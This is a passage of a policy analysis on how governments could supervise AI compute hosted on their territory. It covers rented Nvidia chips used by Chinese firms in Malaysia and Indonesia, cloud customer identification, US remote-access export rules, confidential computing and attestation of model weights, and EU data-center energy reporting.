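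The American government's reaction would also matter, and a compromise like the one over iCloud would be harder to find. Britain could limit its second order to British users because each iCloud account has its own files and keys. A model's weights cannot be divided this way because the same file serves British and American users, so anyone who obtains the copy in London has the whole model. The American government would have reason to object even if the order covered a single server. It would find it harder to object to an order for the London site's job logs, which Britain could limit to work done on its own territory.

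Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection (ADP) made new customers' data easier for British agencies to obtain. If an AI developer withdrew its model from London, however, it would delete the local copy and serve British users from another country, leaving no weights in London for a regulator to examine.

The Investigatory Powers Act is poorly suited to supervising AI safety. It exists to help the police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and related data, so it fits users' conversations with a chatbot much better than weights or training logs. A safety regulator would need a separate law, but like the Act, that law could require operators to set up capabilities before anyone suspects a violation, so that evidence can be collected while it still exists. For example, it could require them to be able to produce job logs within a day, preserve a copy of a model under the developer's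 own keys, and open a test account for an inspector.

Britain would not need to keep such a duty secret. If it published a draft, tenants and the US government could object before companies built anything, and operators could tell their customers what access the regulator would have.

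## Rented AI chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and the customers a host cannot see

The British government knew which company to send its order to, but a regulator in Malaysia or Indonesia may first have to find out who is using the chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's most advanced accelerators have rented them there through chains of intermediaries.

### Three reported rentals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the deal, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* treats as legal. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* traces the sales. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government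 blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres then sold 32 racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that had already lined up INF Tech as a customer. The servers stayed in Jakarta, and INF Tech used them remotely.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud. According to The Decoder, investors including a Singaporean venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, and it has leased servers with Nvidia H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for another 500 racks, with about 36,000 Blackwell chips. Aivres would supply them and Aolani would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Reuters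 put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million. It is unclear who would pay the difference, or who owns the buildings that Aolani and Indosat use.

In the third case, the building is known to belong to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips at this Johor data center for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) adds that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as collateral. If the report about Alibaba is right, the group using the chips also had a financial claim on them. Aolani, by contrast, says its customers neither own its chips nor have any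 claim over them.

YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity. This description could be accurate even if Alibaba used the chips, because a landlord does not need to know who logs in to a tenant's servers.

Most of what the public knows about these users comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. Malaysia's company register listed Megaspeed as the owner of Speedmatrix, but companies do not file customer lists there. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign authority. Two weeks later, in November 2026, the US government put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

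The ministry then began checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, it also said that officials' visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and did not clear the company. A customs check or a visit can show whether the chips are still in Johor, but not whether someone in China has been using them.

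Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centers do not have to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The government could not easily check this estimate. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

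### How one cluster serves many customers

A cluster is a group of servers linked by a fast network. To share a cluster, the operator gives each customer an account and uses the control plane to assign servers to it. Customers can reserve servers for months or take them on demand and pay by the hour. Software and network settings keep customers apart, so a bank's programs cannot read a laboratory's data even if their servers are in the same rack.

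When a customer submits a job, a program called a scheduler finds enough free servers and starts the job on them. If a server fails, the scheduler can restart the job elsewhere from the last saved copy. The same rack may therefore run the bank's job on Monday and the laboratory's on Tuesday. An inspector who records the chips' serial numbers will know that the chips are there, but would need the scheduler's records to learn whose job they were running.

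Resellers make customers harder to identify. A reseller rents a large block of servers under one account and uses its own software to divide it among its customers. The operator bills the reseller and may never learn the customers' names.

To attribute a job to a person or company, an investigator has to trace it from the scheduler's log to an account, and then to that account's billing and access records. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers commonly hold much the same customer details that American investigators can subpoena. Customers can fake many of these details, but they can hardly fake how many chips they rented or for how long, because the operator measures both itself.

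### A site with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a Malaysian landlord owns a data center in Johor, and an American cloud company installs 10,000 AI chips there. The cloud company rents 1,000 to a Malaysian bank and 2,500 to a Japanese company that runs a chatbot, and keeps 500 spare. A reseller in Singapore rents the other 6,000. It rents out 4,000 of them to a Cayman Islands company owned by a Chinese AI developer, and splits the remaining 2,000 among 300 small customers.

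The developer uses its 4,000 chips to train a model for 72 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of that, the training run uses about 10²⁵ operations.

| Who | What they know | What they probably do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The cloud company's name, its floor space and power use, and who enters the building | The cloud company's customers |
| Grid company | How much electricity the site uses and when | How many customers share the site, or who they are |
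| Cloud operator | Three customer accounts, with the chips and hours each one used, and which servers worked together | Who is behind the reseller's account, and which model they trained |
| Reseller | The Cayman company's name and payments | Who ultimately owns the Cayman company, unless the reseller asked |
| Malaysian regulator | The building's permits and the landlord's entry in the company register | Any customer of the cloud operator or the reseller |

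The cloud operator could tell the regulator a lot about the training run without knowing who ordered it. Its bills show that the reseller rented 6,000 chips for 72 days, enough to perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the same efficiency. That limit applies to the reseller's whole account, and it would be the same if the reseller had 300 small customers and no large one.

Network records can distinguish training a model from running a chatbot. Chips training one model constantly exchange results with each other, while a chatbot's servers mostly exchange data with outside users, and their load rises and falls with demand. The operator would see 4,000 chips working together at a steady rate for ten weeks, with little outside traffic. It could report a large training run on the reseller's account, and the reseller could then name the Cayman company. The regulator would need ownership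 records to link that company to the developer.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and his co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compared the providers to banks, which must verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and proposed four roles for providers.

As a securer, a provider would protect model weights and training data against theft. According to the paper, good current practice would stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider would store information that could later connect an incident to a customer. As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and compare what they declared with what their chips appeared to be doing. As an enforcer, it could, for example, withhold a large cluster until the developer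 proved that it had notified the government of the planned training run.

Six commercial providers told researchers that they often already collect the kind of data needed to distinguish types of work, because they use it to improve their services. In research on a public dataset from a university cluster, automated classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers who spoke to the providers warned that commercial clouds are more varied than the clusters in such research, and that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If a provider ran 1,000 large permitted jobs in a year and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would report 50 innocent customers. It would therefore need to ask customers for an explanation before sending their names to anyone.

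A customer can also hide a training run by changing how the job uses the chips, which would probably slow it down, or by dividing the run among providers. In the Johor example, the developer could train for 24 days at each of three providers, and each would record only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and his colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of computation as well as the total, since 4,000 chips working together are conspicuous from the first day. They also want providers to report in a standard format so that someone can combine the reports. If the second provider were in Indonesia, Malaysia would need Indonesian records to reconstruct the full run.

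### What the United States has adopted

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to introduce part of this scheme. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that trained very large models. Critics said that checking everyone would do little against hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American clouds less competitive. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department appears never to have finalized the rule.

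The United States returned to customer checks through export law. BIS had advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 departs from this advice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

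The rule applies worldwide, so it also seems to cover the remote customers whom the July 2026 rule for the UAE left out. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its scheme for validated data centers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

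In the Johor example, the Cayman company's address would not help the developer, because the rules go by where its ultimate parent is headquartered. They also cover access through an intermediary. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should obtain records of the data center's checks on who owns or controls its customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. If a reseller refused to name its customers, the cloud operator could therefore lose its next delivery of chips.

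Checking a customer's name is not enough to apply one exception to the licence requirement. Operators do not need the licence to provide computing power exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which videos to show a user, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could plausibly use many chips this way. But the operator has to know what jobs the customer runs to confirm that they are all for a recommender, because the customer could train a language model on the same chips at night.

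The rule may also face a legal challenge. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS supported that would give it explicit power over cloud access. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

### Malaysia's permit rule and planned disclosure law

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own control on advanced AI chips. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reported that the trade ministry had announced a permit requirement for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin chips. But according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the directive itself covers chips from any country and, on a plain reading, requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use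 them in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The exporter must then notify the ministry 30 days in advance and may need a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit.

Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) says that permit applicants must submit a re-export licence from the country of origin. For American chips, Malaysia would therefore rely partly on the US government's decision. The firm also questions how far the directive affects sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

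The permit rule is useful against smuggling. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them. Such a company now has to consider whether it needs a permit, and customs officers can look for the shipment. The rule does not help identify remote users, because only data crosses the border.

The government now plans to require data centers to disclose their locations, the identities of their operators and "hyperscale" customers (very large cloud companies), their electricity use, and their imports of accelerators that are subject to US export controls. It expects to submit a data-center bill to parliament in 2027.

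In the Johor example, the regulator would learn from this information about the American cloud company and its 10,000 chips. As ministers have described the plan, it would not clearly require anyone to name the reseller, let alone the Cayman company. The regulator could compare declared imports with the chips in the building to help find missing ones. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's objection that electricity figures alone would hardly reveal the number of chips.

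### Where customer identification fails

Malaysia could extend the bill to every company that rents a large number of accelerators, including through a reseller. The American rule already gives operators a reason to collect these companies' names, but they must give the information to suppliers and BIS. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits their Chinese business to 49%. Nvidia and BIS may therefore know more about who is using chips in Johor than the Malaysian government does. The American communications law discussed earlier appears to let operators give Malaysia the same customer records, so Malaysia would mainly need to require them.

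Some of those names would lead to shell companies, which exist mainly to hold assets or contracts for someone else. In 2024, Megaspeed listed MSFusion, another Malaysian company on the Entity List, as a wholly owned subsidiary. By 2026, MSFusion's sole shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. Malaysia can find that name in its company register, but would need records from the Cayman Islands or from the company itself to find out who is behind it.

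Banks investigate the "beneficial owner" of a high-risk customer, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Heim and his colleagues suggest similar checks for customers that rent very large clusters. Malaysia could forbid operators to serve these customers until they had proved who owned them. A customer hiding its owner would then have to produce false documents or a front owner instead of leaving a box on a form blank. This would catch careless customers and make evasion harder for others, but a front owner with real papers could still pass.

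A Malaysian order has little force against a reseller that keeps its customer list in Singapore and has no staff in Malaysia. Malaysia could ask Singapore for help, but even friendly governments do not always share what they know. Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of companies including Megaspeed. It would be more reliable to require the cloud operator to obtain customers' names before it assigns the chips and to keep a copy in Malaysia, much as India requires for payment data.

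Rules are easier to enforce against landlords, because their buildings and staff are in Malaysia. YTL says the American rule does not affect its colocation business, in which tenants bring their own servers. WilmerHale describes the rule as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, which could include a landlord that also looks after tenants' machines. A legal advisory on Mondaq (2026), written before the rule, urged landlords to find out who owns and uses the chips in their halls. But a landlord can check only how many servers arrived. It has no access to the accounts on them, so it has to rely on what its tenant tells it about who uses them.

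A complete and accurate customer list would not show what the customers computed. To learn that, Malaysia would also need job logs like those suggested earlier for India, and even these would identify the company that rented the chips, which is not always the company that gets the model. For example, a Japanese firm could train a model in Johor and sell it to a Chinese firm. The American rule covers some such arrangements, but the evidence would be in contracts and file transfers that a cloud operator has no reason to see.

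To enforce export controls, BIS has to trace a customer's ownership to a headquarters in China. A host state's safety regulator that only wants notice of large training runs does not need to know who owns the customer. It can require the direct customer to give notice and tell the operator to close the account if the customer fails to do so. Ownership matters if the regulator wants to fine the developer, question its engineers or find other copies of the model.

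### Privacy and commercial confidentiality

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. These promises explain why the ministry lacks customer data, but they are a weaker reason for leaving it without any. Cloud providers' privacy policies commonly allow them to disclose records when a government makes an enforceable demand, and Malaysia could pass a law authorizing such demands.

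The commercial objection is stronger. A rival who learned that a laboratory had rented 4,000 chips for ten weeks could estimate the size of the laboratory's next model and roughly when it would be ready. More detailed measurements of the chips' activity might reveal something about the customer's data or methods. Tan recommends a secure, confidential reporting channel. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but customers would still have to trust the government that receives the reports.

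Chinese customers in Malaysia have particular reason to distrust a register meant to supervise AI training, because it could also help Washington find companies to blacklist. Johari said that if American authorities need confirmation, "they can always check with the government". Malaysia has already advised its data centers not to serve the seven companies on the American list. If the new register were also used to exclude listed companies, customers might move to a country that required less disclosure, and Malaysia would lose both the business and the information.

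Malaysia has a lot of data center business to lose. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Bankers told the newspaper that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. American restrictions and the Megaspeed affair caused this delay, so it is poor evidence of how much business Malaysia would lose from a reporting duty alone.

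Heim and his colleagues answer the privacy objection by limiting the duties to the few companies that rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. In the Johor example, a threshold of more than 1,000 chips would exempt the bank and the reseller's 300 small customers. The Chinese developer could try to avoid it by renting through five shell companies with 800 chips each. But all 4,000 chips would have to exchange data to train one model, and the operator could see that traffic. The threshold would therefore have to apply to chips that work together, regardless of how many accounts pay for them.

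## Encrypted model weights and what a seized server reveals

If an operator refuses to reveal what its customers are computing, the host state can have police seize the servers, but it may not be able to read them. In the Operação Influencer case, Portuguese investigators still could not get into some devices three years after seizing them. AI servers could be even harder to examine, because a well-protected model's weights are readable only while the server is running.

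### From the disk to the accelerator

Suppose an American developer rents servers in Portugal from a British cloud company to run a chatbot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the developer could keep the model's weights secret from everyone else, including the cloud company. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.

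The developer encrypts the finished weights on its own computers and copies the encrypted file to storage in Portugal. The largest models have up to a few trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The developer keeps the key in a key service, which is software that releases keys only under rules the developer has set.

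When a server in Portugal starts, it opens an enclave, a part of the machine that no other program, including the operating system, can read. The enclave contains a program that can load and run the model. This program is not secret and contains no keys, so it has to request one from the key service. It sends the service an attestation, a statement that identifies the software in the enclave and is signed with a key built into the hardware. It also sends a temporary public key that the enclave has just created.

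The key service checks the signature and compares the software with the version the developer approved. If they match, the service uses the temporary key to encrypt the weights' key, so only this enclave can decrypt it. The cloud company's network carries the reply, but the company cannot read it.

The enclave then decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for transfer to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own memory. The weights must be unencrypted there because the accelerator multiplies them by numbers derived from the user's prompt. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large models.

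| Stage | Where the weights are readable | Who or what can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| After training | The developer's own systems | The developer |
| On disk in Portugal | Nowhere in Portugal | The key service, under the developer's rules |
| In the server's memory | Inside the enclave | The approved program in the enclave |
| On the accelerator | In the accelerator's own memory | The accelerator needs only a temporary key, which it shares with the enclave |

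The developer can run the key service in its account with the same cloud company, on its own machine, or inside the enclave. Using the cloud company's service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. If the developer uses its own machine in California, no one in Portugal has the key until a server requests it. If the key service runs inside the enclave, the key is in Portugal but never leaves the protected hardware. A RAND report on securing weights calls for this kind of isolation for models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

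Some developers may encrypt only the disk. The weights are then readable in the server's ordinary memory while the model runs, and anyone with full administrator rights on that server could copy them.

### What Nvidia's chips protect

Running a model in an enclave is a form of confidential computing, and it needs support from both the server's main processor and its accelerators. Intel and AMD sell processors that encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer, so that the operator's software cannot read it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's accelerators encrypt data on its way in and out. The weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator, but the hardware isolates them. It blocks other routes to tenants' data, turns off debugging and performance counters, and limits remote management tools to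 checking the health of the card.

Large models need several GPUs, so the connections between them also need protection. On eight-GPU servers from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts this data, but the white paper covers groups of no more than eight GPUs. Each GB300 rack at Sines contains 72 Blackwell GPUs, so a model spread across a whole rack would use more GPUs than the white paper covers.

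Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first platform to do so. Nvidia claims that protected systems run at up to 98% of normal speed. If that is right, developers have little reason to leave the protection off.

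The white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Nvidia aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device that records traffic between the main processor and the accelerator. But the chips cannot stop a host from cutting off their electricity, so the host can always interrupt a model, even if it cannot read it.

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for AI developers that rent entire servers from other companies, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported. The developer runs all the software on the server, and the design keeps the server's owner from accessing the model. According to Nvidia's documentation, the developer's own administrators remain trusted. A host state that wants the weights could therefore try ordering the developer to decrypt them, as Britain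 did with Apple's customer data.

Several AI companies say they use Nvidia's technology to protect models installed on customers' premises. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, uses it with the computer maker Dell to protect weights. Google uses it for Gemini, as IT-Online reported. Deepgram, which makes voice software, keeps its weights encrypted in a similar way. These examples don't show how the companies protect weights in their main data centers. Apple's announced use of the technology on Google's cloud is mainly about users' data, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design rather than what Anthropic has installed.

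Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft's cloud and Nscale among the companies adopting confidential computing. Both work at Sines, but the list does not specify the sites where they are adopting it.

### If police take the servers away

Suppose Portuguese police shut down and remove a rack of the developer's servers. They now have 72 accelerators, which nobody else can use, and they can compare the serial numbers with import papers. But they could not easily run the rack in a police laboratory, because it draws at least 130 kilowatts and needs the data center's cooling.

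The police would probably not get the weights. Turning off a server clears its working memory, and the accelerator destroys its temporary keys when it resets. The drives still hold the encrypted file, but the key service is abroad, and the developer can set it to refuse all further requests. Even if the police restarted the servers before the developer blocked requests, the key would go into the enclave, where the police could not read it.

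Other files on the drives may be more useful. Police could read the enclave's loading program if they found it, although the same program can load many different models. If the developer encrypted individual files rather than the whole drive, the files' names, sizes and dates might still be visible. A series of large files of equal size, saved every few hours, would suggest training, because developers regularly save copies of the weights during a run.

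The drives may also contain very little. Lambda, an American company that rents out AI servers, gives each server its network identity and startup disk through a separate processor that Lambda controls. What looks to the server like a local disk may be storage elsewhere. The scheduler's records, which link jobs to customers, are probably on other machines too. If the management servers are in Portugal, police looking for evidence of a training run could therefore learn more from them than from the accelerators.

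### If officials take over a running site

If officials seized the building without turning anything off, the weights would stay in memory and the chatbot could keep answering. Officials could see how much data the servers exchanged, check the health of the accelerators and copy any readable logs stored on site. They could also query the model through its normal interface if they had an account.

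Without confidential computing, officials might also be able to copy the weights using the administrator rights of the cloud company's local staff. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by making it impractical or uneconomic for a machine's owner or operator to get at the data inside, as Bertani et al. describe in *Confidential Computing*. Officials who take over the operator's role face the same limits. They could still look for programming errors in the enclave's software, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn could expose the weights.

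The companies could meanwhile act from abroad. The cloud company could use its control plane to shut down or reconfigure the servers and close local staff accounts. The developer could stop its key service from releasing the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. After a takeover, the developer could leave it offline.

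Officials could try to block remote commands by disconnecting the site from the internet, but this would also cut off the chatbot's users and the service that supplies the decryption key. The servers could keep the weights in memory until a fault or a power cut. After that, officials could not reload the model unless the key was stored on site and had survived.

| | Police remove servers that are off | Officials take over a running site | What the companies can do from abroad |
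|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips and serial numbers | The same, with working power and cooling | Withhold updates and technical support |
| Disks | Encrypted files and anything left unencrypted | The same, plus any shared storage on site | Delete files on storage they can still reach |
| Logs | Few, unless police also take the management servers | Local records and live measurements | Close accounts and keep headquarters records out of reach |
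| Weights | Unreadable without the key | In use, but unreadable if the enclave works as designed | Shut down the servers and refuse to release the key again |

The companies cannot remotely recover the chips, or any disks and logs that officials have already copied and disconnected.

### What physical possession adds

Physical possession of a server still matters. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that researchers with hands-on access had extracted secrets from systems protected by Nvidia, AMD and Intel technology. The vendors say their products don't promise to stop such attacks, and Nvidia's white paper does exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

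Companies that use these products do not always explain this limit to their customers. Wombatech points out that Microsoft's marketing omits it, and that Cloudflare, an internet services company, says it uses memory encryption to protect data if someone steals a server. Wombatech also objects to Anthropic's statement that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". The same words appear in the paper with Pattern Labs, but as a description of what RAND requires for the most dangerous models.

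Because of Nvidia's exclusion, a developer cannot be sure of meeting that requirement just by turning on confidential computing, and also has to consider who could get physical access to the servers. A host government with a specialist laboratory is a more serious threat than a burglar, and it can gain access lawfully. Some developers may therefore keep their most valuable models out of countries they do not trust, even if the servers there support encryption.

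### Keeping out thieves and inspectors

An enclave releases nothing without the developer's approval, so it blocks a Portuguese safety inspector as effectively as it blocks a thief. It can also reduce what the cloud company knows. Cloud companies often distinguish training from inference by measuring chip activity, but Nvidia disables the performance counters in confidential mode. If the developer runs all the software on a rented server, the cloud company has even fewer records to give the host state.

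From outside the enclave, the cloud company can still see how long a customer rents the chips, how much electricity the chips use and how much traffic passes between them. A training run like the one in the Malaysian example would therefore probably stand out.

Portugal could order developers to turn off confidential computing, but then a dishonest employee of the cloud company could steal the weights more easily. A criminal who stole a capable model could use it against people anywhere, including in Portugal. Users would also lose protection for their conversations, and the developer might move the model to another country.

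Portugal would also gain less from readable weights than it might expect. A safety inspector cannot tell what a model will do by reading a trillion numbers, but can test its answers through an ordinary account. It is harder to verify that the model the inspector tests is the one the public uses, and that other servers in the building are not secretly training a new one.

Nvidia offers a mode that keeps encryption on but makes the performance counters available so that programmers can tune their software. This mode might help with short inspections. A developer could agree to run its servers this way for an hour while an inspector watched how hard different parts of the chips were working. However, the counters could reveal commercial secrets, which is partly why Nvidia normally disables them, and the developer could change the workload as soon as the inspector left.

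### Proof of what is running

Attestation could give Portugal continuing evidence without giving it the weights. The key service already uses attestation to check a server before releasing the key to it. The developer could let a Portuguese regulator run the same check.

Suppose the regulator wants proof that the chatbot it tested in March is still in use in April. The developer gives the regulator the source code of the enclave's program, and the regulator checks that the program can answer prompts but has no function for training. The regulator then builds its own copy of the program and calculates the copy's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone who relies on an enclave be able to make these checks, because if only one party builds the program, that party could add a hidden function.

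In April the regulator sends each server a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing that number and the fingerprint of the running program. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, the regulator knows the approved program is running.

The program's fingerprint does not identify the model, because the same program can load different weights. The developer would need to add a function that also fingerprints the weights and includes the result in the signed statement. The regulator could then see whether the model had changed since March without being able to reconstruct it.

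The regulator could also ask for a copy of the key service's log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to record each use of the key to detect illicit access. The regulator could use the same log to see when servers in Portugal had loaded the model and which approved program had received the key. The log would not cover unencrypted models or models that used another key service.

To rule out secret training, the regulator would have to account for every accelerator in the building. Suppose it has proof that 12,000 of the 12,600 GPUs at Sines are running the approved program, and the operator says the other 600 are spares. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity, those 600 GPUs, working at a third of their peak, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 116 days. An inspector would need to check that the spares were off or require the same proof for them.

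Attestation is also harder for a whole rack than for a single chip. In the programme for a June talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system. The company is also extending attestation to uses beyond confidential computing, such as managing large groups of machines. This might eventually help a host check servers whose owners do not use enclaves.

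The regulator cannot set any of this up alone. The operator has to put the chips in the right mode and pass on the regulator's requests. The developer has to share its source code and accept a program that can answer those requests. Portugal could make this cooperation a condition of a permit, ideally before the chips arrive. Once the site is running, the operator could still stop responding. The regulator would notice immediately, but it could not tell from the lack of response what the servers were doing.

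Portugal would also have to trust an American chipmaker. Nvidia puts a secret signing key into each GPU during manufacture and signs the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Portugal can check that a signature is valid, but not that Nvidia kept the key secret or that the firmware's reports are accurate. If the US government pressured Nvidia to help conceal a workload, the statements might still look normal.

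Outside experts can examine only part of Nvidia's confidential computing system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes researchers' attempt to piece together how the system works from incomplete and scattered information. Only the driver, which connects the GPU to the operating system, was open source. The researchers could only make informed guesses about the parts they could not test, and they reported the security problems they found to Nvidia.

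Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to forge signatures. AI developers rely on the same signatures when they send their weights to other companies' data centers, so a discovered forgery would damage a business much larger than one Portuguese site. This makes routine forgery unlikely, but it is less reassuring about a secret government order affecting a few machines.

The operator may be a more immediate problem. Confidential computing normally protects a tenant from the people who run the building, and even then Nvidia does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks. If Portugal uses attestation to supervise the operator, that operator has physical access to the chips every day. If it extracted a signing key, it could forge the statements it sent to the regulator. Portugal could make this harder by sealing the racks and having its own inspectors check the seals without notice.

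## What the EU's data-center energy reports show

Attestation works only while the operator cooperates. A host state can track electricity use more easily, because servers cannot run without power and the grid company measures what it delivers. Since 2024, the EU has also required data centers to report their energy use every year. The reports are meant to improve energy efficiency, not to supervise AI, but they are the main existing example of governments collecting physical data on these sites. Data centers in the EU used about 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and may use 114 by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

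### What a data center reports

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the combined rated power of their servers, storage and network equipment. Four of the racks at Sines would together exceed this threshold. Reports are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data center industry association, lists 31 data points. Many concern water, waste heat and renewable energy. The table shows those that could help someone estimate AI computing.

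| Reported figure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Roughly how many accelerators the site could run | Includes ordinary servers |
| Electricity used in the year, by the whole site and by the IT equipment | How hard the machines worked on average | Gives no dates within the year |
| Floor area of the computer rooms | Whether the equipment draws enough power per square metre to suggest AI chips | Gives no chip count |
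| Energy from backup generators | Electricity that the grid company's meter misses | Usually small |
| Computing capacity of the servers | Capacity of the main processors | Does not list accelerators |
| Data sent and received in the year | Whether the site exchanged much data with outside users | Text takes up very little data |

The reported figure for computing capacity is a poor guide to AI capacity. Operators add up their servers' scores on a standard benchmark, and the regulation lets them take those scores from a table of main-processor models. They do not have to report how many accelerators a server contains or how fast those accelerators are.

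The traffic figure is weak for a different reason, which is that even a heavily used chatbot would add very little to it. A chatbot that sent a billion five-kilobyte answers a day would send about 1.8 petabytes a year, or less than 0.002 exabytes, and the regulation measures traffic in exabytes. The Commission decided in September 2026 to drop the traffic figures, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), but an AI regulator would not lose much as a result.

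If tenants bring their own servers, the company that runs the building files the report. At Sines, that company would probably be Start Campus rather than Nscale. Start Campus may collect figures from its tenants anonymously and does not have to name the tenants in its report.

### Who sees the figures

Each EU government can see all the figures for data centers on its own territory, and the European Commission can see them for the whole EU. Portugal can look up the figures for a data center in Sines but has no right under the regulation to see those for a site in Spain. Only the Commission could compare the two if it suspected a developer had split a training run between them. The regulation does not specify which national agencies may use the figures, so an energy ministry might hesitate to share them with an AI regulator.

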